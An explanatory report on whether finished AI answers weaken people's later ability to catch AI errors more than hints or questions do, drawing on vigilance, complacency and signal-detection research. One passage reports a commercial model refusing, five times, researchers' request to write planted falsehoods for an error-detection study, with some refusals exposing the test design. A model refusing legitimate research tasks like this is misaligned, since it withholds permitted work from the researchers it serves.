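# Do direct AI answers weaken later human vigilance more than assistance that supports deliberation?

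## What is being compared and what vigilance means

An AI assistant can help a person judge a claim by giving a finished answer, or by supplying hints, questions or evidence and leaving part of the judging to the person. Researchers in psychology, education and human–computer interaction have asked whether finished answers make people worse at noticing mistakes, including mistakes in the assistant's later answers. The question comes from older research on aviation and industrial control, where people supervising a reliable machine often fail to notice when it goes wrong. Most of the experiments with AI are only a few years old, and they use similar names for quite different measures.

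Suppose a man with high blood pressure reads online that fasting two days a week can replace his tablets. He pastes the claim into an AI assistant, which replies that it is false, gives two sentences of reasons and advises him to keep taking the tablets, which he does. The answer is right, and the exchange takes half a minute.

A different assistant, on the same evening, first asks him whether he believes the claim and how sure he is. He half believes it. The assistant then asks what evidence would be relevant, such as whether anyone compared people who fasted with people who kept taking their tablets, and for how long. It lays out some findings on each side and leaves the decision to him. He reaches the same conclusion five minutes later.

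A week later, he asks whether a herbal supplement is safe to take with his medicine. In both versions of the story, an assistant fluently but wrongly tells him that it is. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites an audit in which physicians judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions unsafe. Which version of the man is more likely to catch the mistake?

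### From bare answers to bare questions

His two assistants are near opposite ends of a range of formats, the plainest of which is a bare answer. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) compared eight styles of AI advice on factual claims, with a bare answer as the baseline. This baseline, which they call the Oracle, is a single sentence with the decisive evidence, written in the direct, confident manner they consider typical of current systems.

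Direct-answer formats are forms of assistance that give a finished answer, verdict or recommendation, with or without an explanation. Answers with explanations are included because the reader can still take the verdict and stop there. *Show me the evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction among remedies for overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. It groups explanations with methods that help people understand the system, separately from methods that get people to weigh the evidence themselves.

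In a judge-first format, people commit to their own answer before they see the assistant's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested one such format, the "update" condition, in which participants decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their minds. In a milder variant, the suggestion appeared only on request. In another, participants saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

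Some tools provide evidence without a verdict, which leaves more of the judgment to the person. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) introduced this format as "evaluative AI". The person picks a hypothesis to examine, and the tool supplies evidence for and against it but need not recommend anything. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose basing evaluative AI on formal models of argument, so that several AI models could deliberate over the same hypotheses. Sometimes a tool can withhold its verdict through a change in display alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes one fact-checking assistant that raters saw in several presentations, some of which left out its overall judgment.

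Hints give part of the solution and leave the last step to the person, though how much remains depends on the hint. Learners in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) favoured hints that made the answer easier to retrieve over hints that promoted reflection. At the far end of the range, the assistant only asks questions. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, turned the information behind an AI system's classification into questions for the user. All the formats from judge-first onwards are deliberation-supporting, meaning that they leave part of the judgment to the person.

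It would be a mistake to treat that second group as one thing. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) reports three experiments in which people received a recommendation with an explanation, or the same package after making their own choice, or an explanation with no recommendation. Decisions improved in all three. Only the explanation without a recommendation also produced learning, so on that measure judge-first behaved like a direct answer. (The measure was learning. It was not error detection.)

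Neighbouring formats also differ in more than one way. Removing the verdict from an explained answer gives the person less information and more work, and probably makes the task take longer. Even the 30-second wait, which leaves the suggestion and explanation unchanged, may do more than add time, since its designers expected people to form their own hypothesis while waiting. If people catch more errors after a month of questions than after a month of verdicts, the cause may be the questions themselves or the extra time spent on them.

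A study's label for a format can hide how the assistance worked. In Sabouri and colleagues' study, the 98 participants rated each claim true or false and gave their confidence before they could request advice, so the "direct" baseline was in practice a judge-first format. Users also change the format through how they use the assistant. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people the same assistant and let them use it however they liked during a set of fraction problems. In one experiment, 61% of them said they had used it mainly to get answers, and 27% for hints or clarifications.

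A direct answer is sometimes appropriate. *Disrupting Cognitive Passivity* (2026), which concerns AI help with data literacy, gives the example of an experienced practitioner who needs confirmation late in the work and can reasonably prefer a plain answer to a round of questions. Whether getting the plain answer harms the practitioner later is a separate question.

### Four kinds of weaker vigilance

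Psychologists use "vigilance" for sustained attention during monotonous work, psychiatrists for attention to threats, and clinical neurophysiologists sometimes for a level on the scale between sleep and waking (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020, *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*). For AI advice, the useful sense is closer to Kubsch's, which combines checking what a source communicates with a disposition to act on any problems found. Vigilance here means noticing errors in what one is given and acting on them. It requires both the willingness to check and the ability to tell correct information from incorrect, and a person can lose either.

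The oldest vigilance research is about how people tire during a long watch. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips that marked German submarines as their watch went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, detection accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments found that this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. It often reflects a growing reluctance to report signals more than a reduced ability to perceive them, which is one reason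 a raw count of misses can mislead. The decrement can occur with or without an assistant, and researchers need only compare early items with late ones to detect it.

Complacency is a different failure, which means checking an automated aid less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, and it can happen even when a person is wide awake. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected substantially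 fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. For comparison, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, note that participants who monitored by hand detected over 70% of malfunctions.

In the same experiments, when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise associates complacency with situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it as a shift of attention towards the manual work, and mention the argument that this shift can be rational when the aid is very reliable. Because checking a reliable aid less often is not in itself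 a fault, definitions of complacency refer to some proper rate of checking. Complacency can occur only while an aid is present, because without one there is nothing to check too rarely.

Another concern is loss of skill, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in factory control rooms and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because the machine does it better, then ask a human to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Yet physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they retrieve it often, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Bainbridge also worried that the operators then monitoring automated systems relied on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. Bainbridge remarked that an operator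 who follows a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'", which is nearly the same as the modern complaint about direct AI answers.

Loss of skill can be measured cleanly only after the assistant is removed. While the assistant is available, its correct answers hide gaps in a person's knowledge, and when the person accepts a wrong answer, an observer cannot easily tell whether they were unable to see the error or didn't look for one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) therefore scores people's gains during assisted conversations separately from their unaided judgments of new claims.

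The most recent addition is giving up sooner. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues gave one group 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar, then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem and lost nothing for wrong answers, so a skip was a choice to stop trying. The AI group skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for a control group that had worked alone. The researchers acknowledge that their rule for excluding participants may have kept more weak solvers in the AI group. A second, larger experiment with a better rule found rates of 10% for the AI group and 7% for the control group, a difference that chance could explain. A third, on reading comprehension, found 8% and 1%. The effect looks real, but its size is uncertain, and it appeared only after the assistant was removed. While people had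 the assistant, they skipped less than the control group did. The evidence on vigilance is also indirect, because participants had no planted mistake to find, though people who give up on a problem sooner may well give up on checking sooner too.

### What carries over from radar and cockpits

Complacency carries over best, provided that other work competes for the person's attention. That is true of someone drafting a report with an assistant, as it was of the participants who had to steer and manage fuel, but not of someone who sits down to check one claim. Experiments on AI advice commonly resemble checking one claim. In Sabouri and colleagues' study, for example, participants saw one claim at a time and had nothing else to do. If the cockpit result holds for chatbots, such a study may find people more alert than they would be at work.

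The half-hour limit on attention matters less for everyday use, because someone like the man with the blood-pressure tablets sets his own pace and reads for only a few minutes. It matters more for someone who reviews AI output all afternoon. It can also matter in an experiment, where participants who judge 40 claims in an hour may tire, making the effect of fatigue hard to separate from the effect of the format.

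Chatbot errors differ from those of earlier automation. Gouraud and colleagues discuss operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours of use and who come to underestimate the chance of failure. Chatbots fail far more often than that, according to the audit Kubsch cites. Their errors are also harder to recognize. A trained radar observer knows what a blip looks like, and an operator can usually check the automation against the raw readings, but a false sentence about a drug looks exactly like a true one, and the evidence against it is outside the conversation. Kubsch adds that fluent, confident prose seems trustworthy whether or not it is, and that readers can check it only against what they already know. Catching a chatbot's errors therefore depends more on knowledge and less on watchfulness than monitoring radar did.

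Some older findings also give reason to doubt that requiring people to participate keeps them attentive. Bainbridge noted that plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A user can presumably answer an assistant's question just as inattentively.

The closest precedent for this question is a lesser-known result in *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Several studies found that people trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people trained with rare ones, regardless of how frequent signals were in the test. Earlier experience can therefore change later detection, at least on simple perceptual tasks. If one group's assistant errs more often during the exposure period, that difference alone could change later detection, and researchers would wrongly attribute the change to the format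 of help.

### The claim under test

This report compares direct AI answers with assistance that supports deliberation. Experiments that compare AI assistance with no assistance, such as the randomised ones by Liu and colleagues, can show that assistance does harm, but not which format does more. Both formats might weaken later checking, or neither might. People might also check well while an assistant makes them answer first, then stop checking once it no longer does. Kubsch expects this, and calls the protection that such interfaces give a "walled garden".

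The claim is that past exposure to direct answers lowers later error detection more than equal exposure to help that supports deliberation. "Equal exposure" means the same number of similar problems and the same rate of assistant error, with time on task matched or accounted for. "Later" means on new material after the exposure has ended, with both groups facing the same mistakes. The test may take place with an assistant that is sometimes wrong or with no assistant, and the results could differ. "Error detection" means rejecting what is wrong while still accepting what is right, since a person who has learned to doubt everything has not become more vigilant in any useful sense.

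## How to score error detection

Counting how many final decisions people get right when they work with an assistant is the simplest way to score them, but this overall accuracy is a poor measure of vigilance. The assistant's right answers raise it, its wrong answers lower it, and the two effects can cancel out.

A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how gains from accepting right advice can offset losses from accepting wrong advice. It applies to yes-or-no questions that a person answers alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice. Suppose the person is right 60% of the time alone, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 48% of cases, only the person is right in 12%, only the AI is right in 32%, and both are wrong in 8%. If the person accepts 20% of the wrong advice and 60% of the right advice when the two disagree, final accuracy is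 48 + (0.8 × 12) + (0.6 × 32) = 76.8%.

Suppose that after some months the same person accepts 60% of the wrong advice and 75% of the right advice. The person now accepts wrong advice three times as often as before, but final accuracy is still 48 + 4.8 + 24 = 76.8%.

Researchers need separate scores for cases where the assistant was right and cases where it was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calculates them by comparing first and final answers. If someone starts out right and the AI is wrong, changing the answer counts as overreliance, and keeping it counts as correct self-reliance. If someone starts out wrong and the AI is right, changing the answer counts as correct reliance on the AI, and keeping it counts as incorrect self-reliance. When the first answer already matches the AI's, the case isn't scored, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

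The scheme is awkward for comparing formats, because asking people for a first answer turns any format into judge-first. Researchers can ask for one in a final test that everyone takes, but if they ask during the weeks of exposure, the direct-answer group no longer gets direct answers. A simpler test omits the first answer and records how often people reject wrong items and how often they reject right ones.

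### Ability and suspicion

The catch rate is the share of wrong items that people reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right items that they reject. A person who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. A test that counts only catches therefore rewards suspicion, as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a framework for testing people on work done with AI. Measuring both rates requires both right and wrong items, so a test whose cases all have the same answer, like the one in a study of diagnostic training, cannot supply both.

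Signal detection theory turns the two rates into a measure of ability and a measure of suspicion. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) explain the reasoning in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Applied to AI answers, the theory assumes that each item leaves a person with some doubt. Wrong items cause more doubt on average, but some right items cause more doubt than some wrong ones. The person rejects an item when the doubt exceeds a threshold.

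Assume that doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong items, and take that spread (one standard deviation) as the unit. Put the average doubt for right items at 0, the average for wrong items at d′, and the threshold at k. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The false-alarm rate is the share of right items above the threshold, so z(false-alarm rate) = −k. The catch rate is the share of wrong items above it, so z(catch rate) = d′ − k. It follows that

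d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

This is sensitivity, or how well the person tells wrong items from right ones. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the threshold. That distance is k − d′/2, which works out as

c = −(z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate))/2.

A higher c means that the person needs more doubt before rejecting anything. (In *Beyond AI advice* the sign is the other way round, because the signal there is good advice, and a negative c means readiness to accept it.)

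Suppose that two groups start out alike, and that some months later both have gone from catching 60% of errors to catching 40%.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups at the start | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Group A later | 40% | 8.5% | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Group B later | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Group A rejects fewer right and wrong items but still tells them apart as well as before. Group B rejects right items as often as before but fewer wrong ones, so its discrimination has fallen. Group B's c has also risen, which can mislead, because the group is still just as ready to reject a right item. Its c rose because wrong items now cause less doubt, which shifts the midpoint between right and wrong items from which c is measured. A rise in c is good evidence that a group has become less suspicious only when d′ has held steady.

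Group A needs a reason to doubt, such as a reminder of how often the assistant errs. If the reminder brings the group's catch rate back to 60%, its false-alarm rate returns to about 19%. Raising Group B's catch rate back to 60% the same way would raise its false-alarm rate to about 37%, so Group B needs knowledge or practice instead.

Group A's change in threshold may not be a mistake. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which rises as errors become rarer and falls as missing one becomes more harmful. If one item in ten is wrong, Group A's later threshold is best when a wrong item has about 3.6 times as much at stake as a right one, and its original threshold is best when the ratio is about 6.5. For a man deciding whether to take a supplement with his blood-pressure tablets, the ratio is surely higher than either.

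All of this assumes equal spread, which fails in baggage screening. Sterchi and colleagues asked 31 professional screeners to judge some bags as they would at work, and to pass others only if they could recognize every object as harmless. Ten barely changed how often they rejected bags. Among the rest, the catch rate for familiar weapons and other prohibited items rose from 79% to 90%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, which would suggest they had become worse at the job, although they had only followed a stricter instruction. A likely reason is that some prohibited items are harder to spot than others, so the amount of doubt they cause varies widely. A related measure that allows for unequal spreads, d_a, stayed about the same.

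AI errors probably also vary in how hard they are to spot, from an impossible date to a plausible dose. If the spread for right items is 0.6 times the spread for wrong ones, as in several baggage studies, Group A's sensitivity measured by d_a falls from 0.92 to 0.69, Group B's falls to 0.31, and the diagnosis of "less suspicion, same discrimination" no longer holds. Researchers can estimate the ratio of the spreads instead of assuming it if they collect a confidence rating with every decision, as Sterchi and colleagues did with a further 124 screeners.

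In a small test, someone may catch all ten errors, which makes the z-score of their hit rate infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, which gives a rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%.

### Planting errors

Researchers must know where the errors are to calculate a catch rate, and the surest way is to plant them. Asking an AI model to lie works badly. When Peh and colleagues told a current commercial model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused all five times, and some of its refusals revealed the plan. They now let the model write its answer, then insert the errors with code. The errors imitate two common faults of machine-written summaries, unsupported additions and missing content. The researchers also include statements that are surprising but true, to penalize people who reject whatever sounds odd.

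A planted error should be serious enough to matter. Peh and colleagues call an error serious if, among other things, the recipient would act wrongly on it and a marker can point to it. Difficulty should vary, because a test that everyone passes or everyone fails cannot separate two groups. Participants can also hand the checking back to the AI. Given a faulty draft together with its source, the same model corrected every planted error in all 15 runs. If a study leaves a capable model open on the screen, a high catch rate may reflect the model's checking rather than the participants'.

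The hardest choice is how common to make the errors, because rarity itself changes detection, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In one artificial baggage-screening task, cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, with a shift in c of 1.8 standard deviations and no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest ones. But rarity alone evidently produces Group A's pattern in people who have never used an assistant.

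The low-prevalence effect depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, the effect reverses, and people count more items as belonging to the rare category. Judging an AI's claims resembles sorting at least as much as it resembles visual search, and users seldom find out which answers were wrong, so it is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to chatbots, or even in which direction.

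Frequent errors have the opposite effect, so planting errors distorts the measurement. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Mixing 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones raised detection in the ordinary ones. In a later experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. The more often a letter appeared in the extra displays, the more its detection improved, and detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared there. The benefit did not depend on feedback, so the researchers attribute it mainly to a change in how common students thought each target was.

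These were simple displays, and the boost does not always occur. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted catch trials did no better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to counter the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Still, a study of AI assistance that plants many invented citations risks making its participants good at spotting them, and may reveal little about how well they would catch wrong doses.

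Realistic error rates are hardly practical either. In the audit that Kubsch cites, 5–13% of answers were unsafe. At that rate, a session of 40 claims would contain two to five errors. With two errors, a person's catch rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so researchers must pool results from many people. A reasonable compromise is to keep errors rare during the exposure period, with the same rate and kinds for both groups, and then give everyone an identical final test with more errors. That test will overstate how much people catch in ordinary use, but the difference between the groups can still indicate whether one type of assistance weakens vigilance more.

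### Fake threats at the airport

Airports in many countries already plant fake threats in screeners' daily work. A system called threat image projection merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides as usual and, after detecting the threat, learns immediately that it was fake. The system records the share of fake threats that each screener catches. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose share falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

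Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied the system at one European airport, where screeners caught 88% of the fake threats. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and about a third looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay in plain view where no terrorist would leave them. Of the images with loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with a bag.

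Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that 88% probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would catch, since an unrealistic threat should be easier to spot. They still consider the figure good enough for comparing screeners, because those who catch more fakes also do better in a separate certification test. The same argument would support comparing two groups of AI users on planted errors. But if months of answering an assistant's questions have taught one group to read closely, that group may notice that a false sentence inserted by code doesn't fit the text around it, and its advantage would partly disappear with natural errors. Researchers could ask separate readers to pick out the sentences that look planted, much as the screeners did, and drop those.

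Another weakness of the airport score is that it measures only the catch rate, so it cannot distinguish a screener who is good at spotting threats from one who stops every other bag. The system also has a side effect that airports welcome but researchers would rather avoid. Becker and colleagues cite work in which threat detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system than at others, and screeners said it made the job more engaging.

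### Signs of checking

Planting an error in an AI answer tests whether people catch it, but not whether they checked for errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, verifying it successfully, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured doubt directly. Process measures, which record what people do before reaching a decision, could fill this gap if they predict error detection.

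Opening a source is a sign of effort, but a person can open the right source and still miss the error. The best evidence linking such behaviour to detection comes from a log study in Blanchard and colleagues' review. Researchers put plausible falsehoods into an AI model's responses while 77 people solved a quiz, summarized articles and planned trips. People who accepted more of the falsehoods tended to paste whole paragraphs, skip the initial reading and return to the AI repeatedly. Those who accepted fewer read the task carefully and moved through the text in smaller steps. These patterns come from one study with the assistant present, and they need to be confirmed in new people before anyone uses them instead of planted errors to score detection.

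Edits are easier to interpret as long as someone scores each one, because a raw count combines catches with false alarms. Correcting a planted error is a catch, and changing a true sentence is a false alarm.

If someone accepts an answer too fast to have read it, they did not check it, but taking longer does not necessarily mean they detect errors better. When Sterchi and colleagues told baggage screeners to be stricter, the typical time to clear a harmless bag rose from 5.9 to 9.5 seconds, but the screeners' ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, measured by d_a, did not reliably improve. The longer times accompanied a lower threshold for rejecting bags.

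In visual search, eye movements can show whether people missed a target because they never looked at it or because they looked straight at it without recognizing it. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, extra targets reduced the first kind of miss from 17.8% to 12.5% of displays with a target, but did not reduce the second. The second kind is probably more common with AI answers, since people can read a whole false sentence and believe it.

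Eye movements have less support as a general measure of attention. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, recorded 12 people who supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Longer waits between events led to fewer and longer fixations, and more time on the task led to more blinking. A classifier using such features could tell slow responses from fast ones 56% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. It did not predict errors, and participants' accuracy stayed near 90% throughout.

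Confidence is a useful measure when researchers compare it with accuracy on each item, but high confidence alone shows little. A person who is as sure of wrong answers as of right ones can't use that confidence to spot errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 400 people in which some participants became more confident after relying on AI advice when they should not have.

Willingness to say "I don't know" has the least support, though it is appealing as a sign of care. None of the 18 studies in the review lists it as an outcome. Its meaning also depends on the task. Skipping a question counted as giving up in Liu and colleagues' fraction problems, but declining to judge may be the best answer available when nobody in the room can check a claim. Saying "I don't know" is informative only if people do it more often for wrong items than for right ones.

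Self-reported effort is an especially unreliable measure of error detection. An assistant that asks questions makes people work harder, and they will report this if asked. Their reports show that the two formats differed, but not whether anyone became better at catching errors. Enjoyment can mislead in the opposite direction. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with an AI model more than ordinary searching, even when their decisions were less accurate. They also cite a survey in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. Because the survey relied on self-reports, it cannot establish that these workers missed more errors.

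### Testing with and without the assistant

Researchers can give the final test without the assistant (an unaided probe) or with an assistant that is sometimes wrong (an aided probe). Peh and colleagues connect this choice to an older distinction between "effects with" a technology (what a person and a tool achieve together) and "effects of" it (what the person can do afterwards without it).

The unaided probe tests what people can do alone. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose repeating it at intervals and dividing the change in performance by the time between tests, so that a negative rate means lost ability. They have tried the measure only in a computer simulation. For error detection, performance should be measured as d′ on a mixture of true and false claims, since solving fresh problems is a different skill. Because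 people also learn and forget for other reasons, only the difference in rates between the two formats bears on the claim.

The aided probe tests whether people still check when an answer is in front of them. If the man with the blood-pressure tablets doubts an anonymous web page that says a supplement is safe, then accepts the same sentence from his assistant, he can still judge the claim but has stopped doing so when the assistant makes it. If he believes both, he probably lacks the knowledge to judge it, and a warning about chatbots would do little for him. If he believes the web page but rejects the assistant's claim, that suggests he has learned to distrust the assistant without getting better at judging claims.

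Both groups must use the same assistant in the aided test. If each keeps its own format, the effect of the current help is mixed with the after-effect of the earlier help. People who first take an unaided test full of false claims also learn that falsehoods are common, which may make them more vigilant in the aided test. Researchers can address this by reversing the order for half of each group, or by recruiting more people and giving each person only one of the two tests.

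Peh and colleagues also use a third kind of test. After candidates submit work done with an AI, they lose access to the AI and answer questions about what they submitted. A correct description earns the mark even if the work is wrong, so the test distinguishes submitting a mistake from not knowing what one submitted. The closest precedent comes from programming courses, where roughly one student in three had trouble explaining a program they had submitted, and many of those programs had passed all their tests.

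## Why the format of help might change later checking

If people who received direct answers later catch fewer errors than people who received questions, the direct-answer group may have had less practice judging claims, learned to trust the assistant, or come to expect answers without effort. These causes call for different remedies. Tiredness could produce the opposite result, because questions take more effort and may wear people out.

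### Practice, trust, effort and tiredness

The lost-practice explanation is that people retain what they work out for themselves, so reading a finished verdict does not make them better at judging. If so, d′ should be lower in later tests both with and without the assistant, but only for the kind of judgment people stopped making.

The evidence that AI help deprives people of practice comes mostly from problem solving. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some of them could ask an AI for help. Average scores rose by 1.95 among people without help, 1.66 where help was expensive and 1.32 where it was cheap. This order is consistent with lost practice, but chance could account for the gap between no help and cheap help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026)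 reports that people who were given explanations of where a problem stood tended to perform better later (a correlation of 0.23), while those given the next action tended to perform worse (−0.24). People who wanted the next action may have been weaker solvers from the start. Neither study measured error detection.

A reliable assistant may also give people good reason to stop checking. If so, they should do well without the assistant and badly with it, with a higher c and an unchanged d′, and they should start checking again after a visible mistake. The theoretical paper *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) describes someone who, after one serious error, uses AI as much as before but now verifies its sources.

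Format is less closely connected to trust than to practice. Two assistants that err equally often deserve equal trust, so format should affect trust only if it affects whether people find the errors. Comparing an assistant's verdict with the evidence gives people some chance of noticing a mismatch, which they would almost never notice if they just copied the verdict.

How much people trust an AI depends heavily on whether they find its errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with an AI advisor. In one experiment, students saw the correct answer after every conversation. An always-right advisor persuaded 80% of the students who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth, while an always-wrong advisor persuaded 56% in the first and 35% in the fourth.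 Without that feedback, consistently wrong advisors persuaded students 48% of the time and consistently right ones 38%. Reliance was high at first and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes, so many people may already trust AI advice when they start using it.

Experience with AI may still increase people's trust in its answers. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of respondents who believed that all of an AI's answers to simple problems were correct rose from 22% to 48% over three survey waves. But each wave had only 19 to 32 responses, and the belief may have become more accurate if the systems were improving.

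Liu and colleagues suggest that direct answers change how much effort people expect a task to take. Once an assistant has finished many tasks in seconds, the same work done alone feels harder, which makes the assistant more attractive next time. People who never struggle through a problem also don't find out what they can manage. If this is right, we would expect people given direct answers to abandon difficult checks later, whether or not they have an assistant, but still catch obvious errors. In the second fraction experiment, participants who had mainly asked for answers later skipped 13% of problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%, though participants had chosen how to use the assistant.

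If tiredness matters most, an hour of answering questions should leave people less alert than an hour of receiving answers, and the difference should be gone the next morning. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) expected questions to feel burdensome. They taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems, and after each attempt gave them the correct answer, an explanation or a dialogue of guiding questions. The dialogue nearly doubled the length of the session, yet participants found it less frustrating and less burdensome than the alternatives. The dialogue group also scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the explanation groups on test questions like those they had practised.

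The session took about 20 minutes and contained three practice problems, so it shows little about how people check claims after they have already checked dozens in an afternoon. Direct answers can be tiring too. Some software professionals in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that verifying and correcting AI output took more effort than doing the task without it.

### How Verification Learning Theory works

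*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, October 2026) combines practice and trust in one formal model. It reports simulations and no new data, so its numbers follow from its assumptions and are not evidence about real people. The theory covers a controlled kind of practice in which people see a claim, some evidence and an AI assistant's verdict, and give their own response. They then read a correct explanation from another source, which shows whether the verdict was right and states the rule that decides the case.

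One practice claim is that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who do not exercise regularly. The only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. A finding may not hold for people unlike those studied, so the right response is to withhold judgment. Someone who remembers this rule, and not only the verdict on the drink, can also apply it to a claim about a fasting diet.

Whether people use the rule depends partly on the task. In a copyable task, people give only a verdict, so anyone who trusts the assistant can repeat its verdict without reading the evidence. In a check-requiring task, they have to give an answer that the verdict does not contain. In Trattner's version, they see several changes to how the trial was run and pick the one that would alter the right response. Running it in adults who do not exercise regularly would alter it, but running it for ten weeks instead of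 eight would not. Trattner calls any attempt to apply the relevant rule a check, even if the attempt fails.

Both direct answers and deliberation-supporting help can fall on either side of this distinction. An assistant can give a full verdict and then ask a question that users can't answer by copying the verdict. But a screen that asks users to judge first still accepts a guess, and hints may reveal so much that users have nothing left to check.

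When people can copy the verdict, checking depends on how reliable the assistant seems. They start from what someone has told them and revise it after each explanation:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) / (k + verdicts seen)

Here k is the number of verdicts the statement counts for. Suppose the makers of an assistant say it is right 80% of the time, and a user gives this the weight of ten verdicts (k = 10). If the next twenty verdicts all prove right, perceived reliability rises to (10 × 0.8 + 20)/(10 + 20), or about 0.93. If only sixteen prove right, it stays at 0.8. A warning about errors therefore wears off if the user never sees any, and this happens faster when k is small.

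People always check a verdict if the task requires it and they answer in earnest. Otherwise, they are less likely to check as perceived reliability and the effort of checking rise, and more likely to check as confidence in their own judgment rises. The theory does not specify the exact curve, but the simulations use an S-shaped one. With values from the middle of Trattner's ranges, an average person checks 62% of verdicts at a perceived reliability of 0.8, 24% at 0.93 and 12% at 1.

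Each check leaves a memory trace of the rule, and the strength of the rule at a later time is

strength = ln(e^β + Σ w × (time since the trace)^(−d))

where β is the rule's strength before practice and the sum covers every practice claim that called for the rule. The weight w is 1 if the person made a check. If the person only read the explanation, w is a fraction called ε, which the simulations set between 0 and 0.3. The exponent d is the rate at which the trace fades. It is higher when the rule is already strong, so checks spread over several weeks last longer than the same number made in one session.

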